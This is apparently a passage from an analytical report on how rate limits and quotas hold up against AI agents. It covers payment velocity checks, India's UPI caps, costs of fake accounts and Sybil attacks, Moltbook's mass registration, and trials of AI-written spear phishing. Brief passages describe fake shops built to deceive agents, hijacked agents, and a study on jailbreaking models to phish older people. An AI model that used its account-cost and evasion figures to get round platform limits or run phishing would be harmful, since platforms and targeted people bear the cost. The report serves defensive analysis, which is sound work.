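| Fraudster | Tries 60 stolen cards once each to see which still work | 1 | No check |

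The rule delays the harmless agent without catching the fraudster. If the harmless agent's owner is asleep, its last three orders fail. Had the agent bought everything in a single order, it would have made only one payment attempt, so how much the rule hinders a legitimate agent depends partly on how the agent groups its purchases.

The shop needs a different count to catch the fraudster. PayPal offers a count of the different cards that share a billing postcode, and a shop could also count the cards used on each device. The shopper and the agent each used one card, so a rule triggered by many cards would not affect either of them.

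3D Secure suits agents better than an outright block because it lets owners approve a legitimate agent's order and gives them a chance to notice when an agent is malfunctioning. A thief with only the card number usually can't answer the bank's request. But Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* warns that overusing 3D Secure may reduce sales, and that the bank doesn't always carry out the check when a shop requests it.

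### Why a velocity check isn't a hard cap

A shop can change or switch off a velocity rule that blocks payments, so the rule is not a hard cap. At Stripe, a payment that matches an "allow" rule skips the shop's remaining rules. Shops also have a reason to be lenient, since each false alarm may cost them a sale. Rules can also be too strict, and Nexi's *Ruletype 2* warns that some combinations block every transaction.

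Even a strict rule of five attempts an hour allows 120 payments a day, of any size.

Some systems use velocity as one input to a risk score. Stripe's *Supported attributes* describes a score from 0 to 100, with default thresholds of 65 for elevated risk and 75 for the highest risk. If an agent's burst of orders raised a payment's score from 40 to 60, the payment would still count as normal. The effect of one more purchase depends on the other inputs, so multiplying a velocity threshold by the detection time doesn't give a maximum loss.

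### Do agents make velocity useless?

FICO, an American company that sells fraud-detection software to banks, argues in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* that AI agents undermine payment velocity checks. FICO says speed has been a warning sign because a person can't make hundreds of payments in a few seconds. An authorised agent can, which "kills velocity as a signal". Banks also don't yet know what normal behaviour looks like for an agent. The same page advertises three FICO products as solutions, so the company benefits if banks believe their existing rules are obsolete.

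Agents could make velocity checks a weaker signal of fraud. Suppose fraudsters are using 100 of 100,000 cards, and a velocity rule flags half of those cards and one in 1,000 of the others. The rule raises 50 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so one alarm in three is correct. Now suppose 5 percent of honest cardholders start using agents, and the rule flags one in ten of them. That adds about 500 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 13 is correct. This is still far better than picking cards at random, but it is too weak to justify declining every flagged payment.

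The damage is smaller for rules that measure something other than speed. An agent working for one person has little reason to use 60 different cards, and most of its payments should go through. Many declined payments, or many cards used from one device, would therefore still be suspicious.

Payment velocity is least useful as a signal when one company's servers shop for thousands of customers, because a count by device or internet address would combine all their orders. A count by card would still separate the customers.

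Ordinary shopping agents may not make hundreds of payments in seconds. Business Standard's *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (2026) reports that Nirav Kamdar of Amazon Pay told an Indian finance conference in October that he expected agents to start with routine payments such as utility bills and subscription renewals. Pramod Mulani of the payment company Juspay suggested travel bookings. A household needs only a few such payments a month. FICO also says that older fraud models still have a place, a more modest claim than the one about killing velocity checks.

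### Figures on declined agents and malicious bots

Payment processors describe wrongly declined agents as a real problem. Reshmi Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, says shops have spent 15 years building tools to keep bots out, but these tools can't yet tell a customer's agent from a malicious script, so they either block honest purchases or let fraud through. Suresh doesn't say how often either happens, and she works for Worldpay, which sells software to detect agents.

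Some legitimate agents fail for reasons unrelated to velocity. European law requires strong customer authentication for many online payments, and Suresh writes that the current rules can prevent an agent from completing a purchase. Even an ordinary order may fail because the agent can't complete a step the law expects a person to perform.

Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) reports that malicious transactions started by bots rose 25 percent over six months, and 40 percent in the United States. Visa can see payments at many banks and shops, which makes its data more useful than one shop's experience, but the report doesn't give the number of transactions behind the percentages. A bot can be a simple script, so the rise doesn't show how much AI agents contributed.

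Visa also found that posts mentioning "AI Agent" in criminal forums rose by more than 450 percent. This increase measures interest rather than fraud. Like FICO and Worldpay, Visa has something to sell, and it presents its own system for identifying agents as part of the solution.

If agents could prove who they were, banks could give them a higher velocity threshold and keep the old one for everyone else. In the example above, about one in three alarms on cards that agents didn't use would again be correct. The proof would have to be hard to fake, since fraudsters would also want the higher threshold.

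### Card tokens tied to an agent

Visa and Mastercard are trying to provide such proof with tokens, which are substitute card numbers that let a customer pay without giving the shop or app the real one. A card network can tie a token to one agent, making it of little use to anyone else.

Visa launched a service in April 2026 that checks agent platforms and issues tokens to them. Suresh describes it as a pilot with a handful of partners and says a broader rollout is planned during the year. Mastercard's framework, Agent Pay, works similarly, and some payment processors already support it. Both let shops accept agents through their existing card arrangements. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also helps a shop check which agent it is dealing with and what the agent may do.

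Business Standard reports that Rishi Chhabra, Visa's head in India, said at the October conference that agents must act within limits that consumers set. In *The Future of P-AI-ments*, David Capezza (2026), Visa Europe's chief risk officer, writes that consumers must also be able to see what an agent is doing and step in.

Systems outside the agent enforce payment limits. When the shop submits a payment, the network can check it against the token's restrictions, and the cardholder's bank then approves or declines it. The shop can add its own rules, such as the spending cap Suresh suggests, above which a person must approve the order. The cardholder's limit, like an advertising budget, protects the owner only if the agent can't raise it.

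A purchase can stay within the limit and still be wrong. Suppose an owner asks for inexpensive headphones and sets a $200 limit, and the agent buys a $190 pair when a $40 pair would have done. No check on the payment would catch the mistake, because the token is genuine, the agent is authorised and the price is allowed.

A fake shop can also take a payment within the limit. Visa warns of fraudulent shops built to deceive agents, with very low prices and pages that pass automated security checks. When an agent pays, the criminals can steal the card details and use them elsewhere. A token tied to the agent should make the stolen details much less useful, but the owner may still have paid for goods that never arrive. A velocity check wouldn't stop the first purchase, because it is only one payment.

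The rules on who pays for such mistakes are incomplete. Suresh writes that fraud is fairly well covered, because the bank that issued the card generally bears the loss if the agent and token are genuine. Liability is much less clear when an agent misunderstands an instruction. Regulation E, the American rule on disputed electronic transfers, treats a payment as either authorised or unauthorised, and the headphone purchase doesn't fit neatly into either category. American Express has promised to protect cardholders who buy through registered agents, but that doesn't settle what the shop might lose.

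One proposed remedy is a signed record of what the owner asked for, which Google and Mastercard are developing ways to create. The record could help an owner whose agent bought the wrong thing, or a shop whose customer falsely blames an agent. A precise instruction such as "Buy these headphones for no more than $50" would settle the dispute, but a vague one such as "buy something inexpensive" might not.

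### India's hard caps

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), lets people in India pay directly from their bank accounts by phone. In August 2026, it handled 24.51 billion payments worth ₹29.82 trillion, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *India Preparing Framework to Allow AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*. The average payment was about ₹1,200 ($13).

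UPI Circle lets an account holder give other people limited permission to spend. NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024) announced that an account holder could authorize up to five people, each with a limit of ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month. In October 2025, NPCI extended UPI Circle to devices and software. The law firm Khaitan & Co regards this as a foundation for payments by AI agents such as chatbots.

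The lawyer Namrata Dubey sets out the rules in *UPI on Internet of Things*. Each device or software profile has the same two limits as a person, and can spend no more than ₹5,000 in total during the first 24 hours after linking. It can pay only merchants in India, so a faulty agent can't use this route to send money to a private person. The permission lapses after six months without use. The owner's bank must check the device or user and its authorisation before it releases any money.

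These caps make the maximum loss easy to calculate. A newly linked agent can cost its owner at most ₹5,000 (about $53) on the first day and ₹15,000 ($158) in the first month. After the first day, three payments can use up a month's allowance, perhaps within a minute, so detecting a fault on day three instead of day 20 might save nothing. Once the allowance is gone, the owner can't lose any more until the next month, which may begin the following day if the limit resets by calendar month.

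An owner can link up to five devices or software profiles. If all five malfunctioned, they could transfer at most ₹25,000 in total on the first day and ₹75,000 a month.

UPI's other relevant feature, Reserve Pay, has a separate cap for each merchant. NPCI's *Brand Guideline* explains that the user sets aside an amount with one merchant, and the merchant can then take several payments from it. Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay* says the user can reserve at most ₹10,000 for up to 90 days. The user enters a PIN once, and later payments need no approval. Razorpay demonstrates the feature with ChatGPT and Gemini.

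The table gives the most that an owner could lose, assuming that the owner approves no new Reserve Pay amounts during the three months.

| | UPI Circle | Reserve Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Counting unit | Device or software profile | Merchant |
| Largest payment | ₹5,000 | ₹10,000 |
| First 24 hours | ₹5,000 | ₹10,000 |
| One monthly allowance | ₹15,000 | ₹10,000 |
| Three monthly allowances | ₹45,000 | ₹10,000 |
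| Five units over three months | ₹225,000 | ₹50,000 |

With one merchant, Reserve Pay has the lower ceiling after the first month's spending. But its ceiling grows with the number of merchants:

greatest loss ≤ number of merchants × ₹10,000.

An owner who reserved the maximum with 20 merchants could lose ₹200,000, or about $2,100. A device linked through UPI Circle could spend only ₹15,000 a month across all merchants.

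Banks currently prevent this multiplication by allowing only one reserved amount per user, which keeps the ceiling at ₹10,000, according to Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs*. Pine Labs expects them to relax this limit. NPCI's rule allows one active reserved amount per merchant, according to *NPCI Circulars*, an AI-generated index of the corporation's rules. The protection therefore seems to come from the banks' caution, and they could remove it without any change to the ₹10,000 cap.

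The PIN is a further safeguard, because an agent that uses up the reserved amount can't reserve more unless the owner approves it or has given the agent the PIN. Sharing the PIN would defeat much of the purpose of both systems, since the agent could then make ordinary UPI payments. *NPCI Circulars* puts the ordinary limit on a payment to another person at ₹100,000, which is 20 times the cap for a linked device.

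Stopping an agent partway through a reserved amount may be slow. Pine Labs says that customers can't cancel the reservation in their payment app and must ask the merchant to release the money. According to the index, customers keep the right to cancel, so practice may differ from the rule. Banks must notify customers of each payment, but Reserve Pay requires no notice beforehand. An owner could therefore learn of a wrong purchase immediately but be unable to cancel in time to prevent another.

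UPI limits some actions that move no money. According to the index, a user can check an account balance 50 times a day in each app. An agent that checked every ten minutes would reach that limit in just over eight hours, and might then have to shop without knowing the balance.

### The Unified Agent Protocol

NPCI is also developing the Unified Agent Protocol, a national standard for payments by agents. Deccan Chronicle reports that it is expected to build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay and let agents make small payments without approval for each one. Users would set rules about when agents can pay and how much. The plans include spending limits, identity checks, a record of each agent's actions and rules on liability. The ₹10,000 cap and its 90-day period may also change for agents.

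NPCI had planned to launch the protocol in Mumbai on 10 September 2026 but postponed it the evening before. The protocol still needed clearance from India's central bank, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). People familiar with the matter said the work would take another few months and focus on protecting users and deciding who is responsible when an agent exceeds its authority. In late October, industry leaders were still calling for clear rules on both.

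Agents can already make some UPI payments without the national protocol, through P3P, a protocol Pine Labs launched in 2026. Until then, agents couldn't complete purchases because UPI required a person to approve each payment, according to The Paypers' *Pine Labs launches P3P agentic payment protocol on UPI*. P3P can draw on Reserve Pay, in which case the ₹10,000 cap applies. The delay to the national protocol therefore holds back common rules on identity and liability more than it holds back payments.

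### Counting by merchant or across the network

Most of the velocity checks above share Reserve Pay's weakness, because they count each merchant's payments separately. Some, including Adyen's and PaynetEasy's, also count each of a merchant's accounts separately. In PaynetEasy's example, a card is used for two payments in one of a company's merchant accounts and three in another. The rule counts these as two and three unless the company asks for a combined count of five. An older CyberSource system, Fraud Manager, combined all of one merchant's accounts in a central database, but it still didn't count payments at other companies' shops.

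If 20 unrelated shops each allow five attempts an hour on one card, a faulty agent could make 100 attempts in an hour without triggering a rule at any of them. The card network and the bank that issued the card would see all 100. Research on payment fraud has found that criminals exploit the gaps between merchants' separate counts, so a bank or network needs to keep its own count.

Network-wide counting can block legitimate purchases by agents. If an agent buys groceries, medicine, a present and two train tickets from five sellers within a minute, each seller sees one ordinary order, but the bank sees a burst of five and may decline some of them. A wrong decision by one shop loses only one order, but if the bank blocks the card, neither the agent nor its owner can use it anywhere.

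A shop also knows what is in the basket and whether the customer often places large orders, which the bank usually doesn't. It can therefore judge a burst of orders better than the bank, but only orders placed with that shop. The bank can count payments on its own card across shops, but it misses payments that the same agent makes with another bank's card.

Suresh says the payment processor Worldpay can follow the same agent across many shops, and suggests scoring agents by how often customers return what the agents buy or dispute the charges. Such a score could reveal an agent that buys at a normal speed but keeps buying the wrong things. To use the score to limit one faulty agent, the processor would also have to tell one owner's agent from another's, because a million people may use the same shopping assistant.

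## How multiple accounts multiply a quota

A per-account quota restrains an operator only if another account is hard to get. Security researchers call the use of many identities by one party a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an AI agent could pose as many separate parties to fake a consensus or inflate a reputation, much as hired teams write fake product reviews. Getting around a quota is easier, because each extra identity only needs its own action counter and doesn't have to convince anyone.

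According to *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), the computer scientist J. R. Douceur showed in 2002 that a system without a central authority can't, in general, stop one party from presenting several identities. Google and X control their accounts centrally, but they often don't know which accounts belong to the same person. Many platforms therefore try to make each account cost something, usually by asking for a phone number.

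### The cost per permitted action

Dividing the cost of an account by everything the account may do before it closes gives

cost per permitted action = account cost ÷ (quota × account lifetime).

Suppose an account costs 10 cents, and the platform allows each account 50 posts a day and closes it after ten days. The account can make 500 posts, so each post costs 0.02 cents. An operator who wants 50,000 posts a day needs 1,000 accounts at a time. These cost $100 and last ten days, which works out to $10 a day. At X's official price of 1.5 cents per post, the same posts would cost $750 a day.

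A platform can raise this cost by making accounts more expensive, lowering the quota or closing bad accounts sooner. If nothing else changes, doubling the price of an account has the same effect as halving the quota or the time a bad account stays open. But among honest users, a higher price affects everyone who joins, a lower quota affects everyone who is busy, and closing bad accounts sooner affects only those whose accounts the platform closes by mistake.

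The formula applies mainly to misuse, because a malfunctioning agent usually stays in its owner's account. If it does try to get another account, a price of 10 cents is unlikely to stop it.

Account lifetime is hard to measure from outside. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, once paid €300 for 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers, or about half a cent each. Four in five of these were still online four weeks later. The test tracked the purchased activity rather than the accounts behind it, so it gives only a rough idea of how long the accounts stayed usable. In the centre's 2024 test, most platforms still struggled to remove fake accounts, and X did comparatively well by removing half of those identified. If the account in the example lasted four weeks, each post would cost 0.007 cents.

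### Goodman and Rounthwaite's model

Goodman and Rounthwaite analysed outgoing spam in a similar way in 2004. In their simplest model, an account costs C, each message draws a complaint with probability p, and the provider closes the account at the first complaint. A spammer can send 1/p messages on average, so each message costs

C × p.

The daily cap doesn't affect this result because an account with a lower cap lasts proportionally longer. In this model, the cap multiplied by the account's lifetime is always 1/p.

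Goodman and Rounthwaite estimated C from the puzzle that free email services had begun to require at sign-up. One of the researchers could solve eight puzzles a minute, which at $10 an hour comes to about 2 cents each. With one complaint per 1,000 messages, the puzzle added 0.002 cents to the cost of a message. The cheapest spammers they found charged 0.0025 cents per message, and prices of 0.01 cents or more were common, so spam remained profitable.

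Goodman and Rounthwaite proposed charging only when an account is new, because charging for every message would work but would annoy honest users. A user would solve one puzzle per 100 messages for the first 1,000 messages and none after that. Many spam accounts would close before they reached the free period, so a spammer would pay about 0.012 cents a message. An honest user who sent 10,000 messages would pay a sixth of that per message. A single payment of $1 per account, with a cap of 400 messages a day, would raise the spammer's cost to 0.05 cents a message. That was about the most that spammers earned per message in the reports Goodman and Rounthwaite reviewed.

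They also suggested a way for honest users to get a larger quota without opening more accounts. A customer could buy several allowances within one mailbox, and each complaint would cancel one of them. A spammer would gain nothing by splitting the same purchase across several mailboxes. Under Microsoft's limit on organisations, splitting does bring a gain, because small organisations get more recipients per licence.

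AI agents weaken two of the model's assumptions. The cost of solving a puzzle depended on human labour, but AI models can now solve many of them. Agents can also write each recipient a polite, relevant message, which may draw fewer complaints. If complaints fell from one in 1,000 messages to one in 5,000, an account with a cap of 100 messages a day and a two-day delay before closure could send about 5,200 messages instead of 1,200. The cost per message would fall by 77 percent.

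Goodman and Rounthwaite considered the complaint rate more important than the daily cap. They wanted a standard, easy way for recipients to complain. They also wanted email providers to hide complaints from the sender, because some spammers removed people who complained from their lists and kept emailing everyone else.

### The Cambridge index of verification prices

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) provides much newer data on one part of the cost of an account, phone verification. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they accept a new user, and a market for these verifications has developed. The team's Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, introduced in *Science*, tracks their daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

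The researchers identified 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. They calculate prices from four vendors at a time and keep others in reserve, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, though COTSI's *Methodology* says they use five at a time. A script records the price and stock for each platform in each country. The index weights each price by stock, so a large supply of cheap verifications pulls the average down.

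The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The platform prices are averages across countries, and the country prices are averages across platforms.

| Platform | Price | Country | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 | Russia | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | United States | $0.26 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | Australia | $3.24 |
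| Telegram | $0.89 | Japan | $4.93 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | | |

Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. A verification in Japan costs 19 times as much as one in the United States. Strict rules in one country do little to protect a platform that treats accounts from every country alike, because buyers can use accounts from the cheapest country. An account registered in Russia, for example, can post about an American election on Facebook, and most readers won't notice where it was registered.

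WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so an operator who wants to look local has to pay the local price. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram. The researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence campaigns raised demand, though prices alone can't show who was buying.

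The price of verifying an account is only part of the cost of a working one. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 percent with another. If buyers paid for failures too, a 10-cent verification would cost 48 cents per success with the first vendor and about 11 cents with the second. The price also leaves out equipment and labour, and it doesn't show how long the account will last or what quota the platform gives new users.

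The retail price of fake comments suggests that these other costs matter much more than the cost of accounts. COTSI cites research from 2022 and 2023 in which €10 bought about 200 comments, or 5 cents each. If the account costs 0.02 cents per comment, as in the earlier example, it makes up less than half a percent of that price. The rest covers writing, running the accounts and the seller's profit. Making accounts ten times as expensive would then add only about 4 percent to the price. AI agents can cut the cost of writing, which would make accounts a larger share of the total. A higher account price might therefore deter an operator with agents more than one with paid writers.

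### Identity amortization

A platform that requires a phone number may assume that each new account costs at least as much as a number. If one number can verify five accounts, each account costs the operator only a fifth of the number's price. Maleki and colleagues call this saving identity amortization.

Let K be the price of a number, m the number of accounts it can support, and c the other costs of each account. An account with its own number costs K + c. When m accounts share a number, each costs K/m + c. A platform that ignores sharing therefore overestimates the operator's cost by a factor of

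(K + c) ÷ (K/m + c).

This factor can never exceed m. It comes closest to m when the other costs are small.

Maleki and colleagues applied the idea to Google accounts, using prices from 2013 and 2014. A single verification cost 14 cents, while a phone number that could verify five accounts cost between 14 and 42 cents. Other costs came to about half a cent per account. Sixty accounts cost $8.74 with separate verifications, $2.02 with shared numbers at the low price, and $5.38 with shared numbers at the high price. An estimate that ignored sharing would be 1.6 to 4.3 times the cost with sharing. Verified accounts sold at the time for as little as 8.5 cents, less than the 14.6 cents needed to verify one separately. This price is consistent with sharing, though sellers may have saved money in some other way.

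Maleki and colleagues then reran their model with Cambridge's recent verification prices for the United States and Britain, keeping the other inputs. The estimates were 1.2 to 4.3 times too high. The model covers only one service, so it misses the saving from using one phone number on several platforms. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, said one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. The Cambridge prices probably already reflect some of that saving, since vendors recover the cost of a card from many sales.

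Sharing lowers the account cost in the formula for cost per permitted action. If an operator could cut the 10-cent account in the earlier example to a third of its price, each post would cost about 0.007 cents instead of 0.02 under the same quota.

Raising prices can be a poor remedy. Suppose a phone number costs 42 cents and the price of a single verification rises by one cent. An honest person with one account pays the extra cent, but the operator with 60 accounts doesn't, because sharing numbers among accounts was already cheaper. Limiting each number to three accounts works much better. It raises the operator's bill from $5.38 to $8.74 and costs a person with one account nothing, though it can inconvenience people who have good reasons to keep several accounts on one phone.

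The same problem arises with other shared resources. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, relies on servers called relays and limits how many can share an internet address. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight. To control a quarter of the relays that serve as one of Tor's directories, an attacker would need 938 relays, which would occupy 469 addresses under the old limit but only 118 under the new one. Maleki and colleagues calculate that the change cut the cost of such an attack by between 8 and 72 percent, depending on how the price of an address compares with the cost of running a relay. They don't have evidence that anyone took advantage of the change.

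### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and comment, opened in late January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected. It listed only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a simple loop could create millions.

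Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) gives the figure as 1 million. If the lower number is right, his agent registered a third of all Moltbook accounts, and everyone else averaged about 59 accounts each.

The number of people may also be below 17,000. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) explains that the owners were X accounts. One person can have several X accounts, so Moltbook's count of owners depended on how well X counted its users.

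Smithery's *Moltbook*, an undated guide for agents, lists limits of one post every 30 minutes and 50 comments an hour. At that rate, one agent can make 48 posts a day, and 500,000 agents can make 24 million. The whole site was receiving about 43,000 posts a day at the end of January. Since another account cost almost nothing, the post limit barely restricted an operator willing to register more agents.

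Registration figures were a poor guide to activity because most registered agents did very little. Li counted 55,932 active agents over 14 days, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 in the site's first two months.

Li found that four accounts with closely coordinated timing had produced 32 percent of all comments on Moltbook, and that their share fell to 0.5 percent after the platform intervened. According to Li, Moltbook had no limits at the time to stop an operator from posting thousands of times a minute. A strict cap per account would have kept those four accounts from dominating the comments, but stopping Nagli's agent would have required a cap on accounts per owner.

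### Identity checks and personhood credentials

If a platform could apply quotas per person instead of per account, an operator with 1,000 accounts would have the same quota as an operator with one. Agents acting for the same person would share that person's quota.

The most direct method is an identity check, in which the platform, or a company it hires, compares the applicant with an official document and allows one quota per person. This greatly reduces privacy, because someone holds a record linking a real name to an account. People without documents, or with good reasons to stay anonymous, may have to stay off the platform. Moltbook held far less sensitive data than passport scans, yet its unprotected database exposed the email addresses of thousands of people who expected them to stay private.

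Identity checks also fail when people use someone else's identity. The spammer who plagued EarthLink in the early 2000s used 343 stolen identities. Mukherjee and Schmitt (2023) note that some disinformation campaigns employ people who impersonate others, including dead activists.

An issuer gives someone a personhood credential after checking once that they are a real person who doesn't already have one. The holder can then prove this to a website without giving a name. In one common design, the website sees a pseudonym that stays the same whenever that person returns, so it can spot a second account. Each website sees a different pseudonym, which makes it hard for websites to combine their records.

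The issuer still knows who has a credential, and anyone it wrongly refuses could lose access to many websites at once. Also, if a website accepts credentials from three issuers that don't compare their records, one person could get three quotas.

People can also lend or sell their credentials. Mukherjee and Schmitt argue that uniqueness is hard to establish without a central authority and the user's cooperation, and that most services can't directly tell whether users share credentials. They discuss hardware that is difficult to copy, and credentials tied to digital money that owners would lose if they revealed the credentials. But if a website counts devices, somebody with five devices gets five quotas.

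Renting a real person's credential could still cost much more than buying an account. Suppose a website allows each person 20 messages a day to strangers, and people will rent out their credentials for $5 a month. An operator gets 600 messages a month from each credential, at about 0.8 cents each. That is 40 times the cost per post in the earlier example, and well above 0.05 cents, the top of the range Goodman and Rounthwaite gave for spammers' earnings.

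### Anonymous rate limits and agent registration

An anonymous rate-limited credential enforces a quota without giving the website even a pseudonym. If the limit is 20 messages a day, the credential can produce 20 valid tokens each day, each good for one message. To send a 21st message, the holder would have to reuse a token, which the website would detect. The tokens show that the sender is within the limit, but not who the sender is or whether two messages came from the same person.

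This offers the most privacy of these methods, although a website may still guess who someone is from the timing or content of messages. The anonymity also makes complaints harder to act on, because a website that can't link today's spam to yesterday's can't close the spammer's account, which Goodman and Rounthwaite's model assumes it can do. The system needs an extra way to block a holder without identifying them.

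People could also sell their unused tokens. Someone who writes to two strangers a day has 18 to spare. If 1 percent of a million holders each sold 18, buyers could send 180,000 messages a day while every credential stayed within its limit. A lower quota would leave people less to sell, but it would also restrict those who sometimes need to send more.

Agent registration ties each agent to an owner. Meta has bought Moltbook, and in an internal message Meta executive Vishal Shah described a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*. Such a registry could help the recipient of an unwanted message find out who is responsible for it. It could also expose the owner's private affairs, because an agent leaves a record when it books medical appointments or looks for a new job.

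Registration limits an owner's total quota only if the registry also limits the number of agents per owner, as India's UPI Circle does for linked devices. Open registries can attract large numbers of fake participants. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains and rating their work. On the Base blockchain, the study flagged 92.6 percent of the ratings that claimed proof of payment as Sybil activity. The rate was the same for ratings with no evidence, so a claimed proof did not indicate an honest rating. The study argues that these proofs would be useful only if the system checked that a payment had reached the rated agent before the rating appeared.

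None of these methods protects against an attacker who takes over other people's agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this as another way to carry out a Sybil attack. An attacker who controls 1,000 agents belonging to 1,000 real people gets 1,000 quotas, even if the platform counts people perfectly.

### A cap on named authors

Academic conferences can show what happens when a quota applies to real people, because researchers publish under their own names and want credit for their work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions for its 2027 meeting. The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video of an author explaining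 the work.

The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each. In November 2026, the conference's public list showed 1,665.

Researchers may have stayed within the cap, since five papers is far more than many authors would normally submit to one conference. Suppose a conference received 800 papers and its authors averaged 1.5 submissions each. If they all increased to five and worked in teams of the same size, the total would reach about 2,670 without anyone breaking the rule. New authors could raise it further, since each would have their own quota of five.

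The total might have risen even more without the cap, because an author with a capable AI system could have submitted dozens of papers. But there is no comparable conference without a cap, so it is hard to tell how much difference the cap made.

The video and the public list work differently from the cap because they burden a researcher again with each submission. Every paper needs a recorded explanation, which takes time, and a weak paper can damage its author's reputation. An operator, by contrast, can spread the cost of an account over thousands of posts. The video and the list don't seem to have deterred enough submissions to keep the total near its old level.

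A limit tied to real names can also be evaded. A researcher who has reached the five-paper limit could ask a colleague to submit a sixth paper without the researcher's name on it. The researcher would lose the credit, which probably makes this rare. Spammers and scammers don't want credit, so they could more easily evade such a limit by borrowing names.

To keep the total at 800, STOC would need a cap on the whole conference and some way to share out the places. A lottery would turn away good papers along with bad ones. Accepting papers in order of arrival would favour whoever produced them fastest, often the authors who relied most on AI.

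## Serious harm from few actions

Sending limits were well suited to stopping bulk spam because each message earned the spammer almost nothing. They needed millions of messages to make a profit, so a cap of a few hundred a day made any one account nearly worthless. AI agents can also do harm with only a few hundred messages, or a single action, and a quota loose enough for ordinary use will usually allow it.

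### What a spam message was worth

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) was the first large-scale measurement of what spam earned. The researchers studied Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam for its operators. They replaced the links in some of Storm's emails with links to harmless copies of the advertised websites, so they could count visitors and buyers without anybody losing money.

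Over 26 days, Storm sent 347,590,389 of these emails for an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted about 24 percent of them. The copied site had 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. Their orders would have come to $2,731.88.

That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails. An account that sent 500 could therefore expect

500 × 28 ÷ 347,590,389 = 0.00004 sales,

worth 0.4 cents. At 500 emails a day, it would need 68 years to make one sale. Even at the 2,000 a day that Google allows a paid mailbox, it would need 17. An ordinary mailbox would probably get more of its mail delivered than Storm did. But if every email had reached a mail server, one sale would still have taken 16 years at 500 a day.

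Storm could make money only because it had so many computers. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5 percent of the network, and that the whole pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day. Paying someone else to send the emails they tracked would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times the resulting sales. Because the campaign would then have lost money, the researchers suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves.

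Spam that spread Storm's own software succeeded more often. Of 83.7 million emails about a fake electronic postcard, 316 led someone to run the program, a rate of one in 265,000. At that rate, an account sending 500 emails a day would have needed about 17 months to infect one computer.

Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. The rates are old and come from one botnet, but they explain why a daily cap once seemed a sensible defence.

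### Trials of personalised phishing

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or give away a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. Researchers have recently tested how well AI-written spear phishing works, using harmless links.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The click rate was 12 percent in the group that received ordinary phishing emails, 54 percent in the groups that received emails written by human experts or by AI, and 56 percent in the group that received AI emails a person had checked. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives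 the same rates. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for AI emails could plausibly be from 35 to 71 percent.

The click rate was much lower among older people. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11 percent) clicked, a rate of 4.5 percent per email. No group received emails written by people, so the trial can't show whether AI did better. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about email and received up to three messages within a few days, which may have made them more careful.

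A much larger trial found a smaller effect than the 2024 one. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university. Personalised AI emails got clicks from 10 percent of recipients, compared with about 4 percent for generic phishing. Personalised emails written by a human researcher got clicks from 24 percent, but only 99 people received one.

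The table applies each click rate to 500 emails.

| Trial and type of email | Sample | Click rate | Clicks per 500 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues: ordinary phishing | about 25 people | 12% | 60 |
| Heiding and colleagues: human experts | about 25 people | 54% | 270 |
| Heiding and colleagues: AI | about 25 people | 54% | 270 |
| Heiding and Lermen: AI, older people | 268 emails | 4.5% | 22 |
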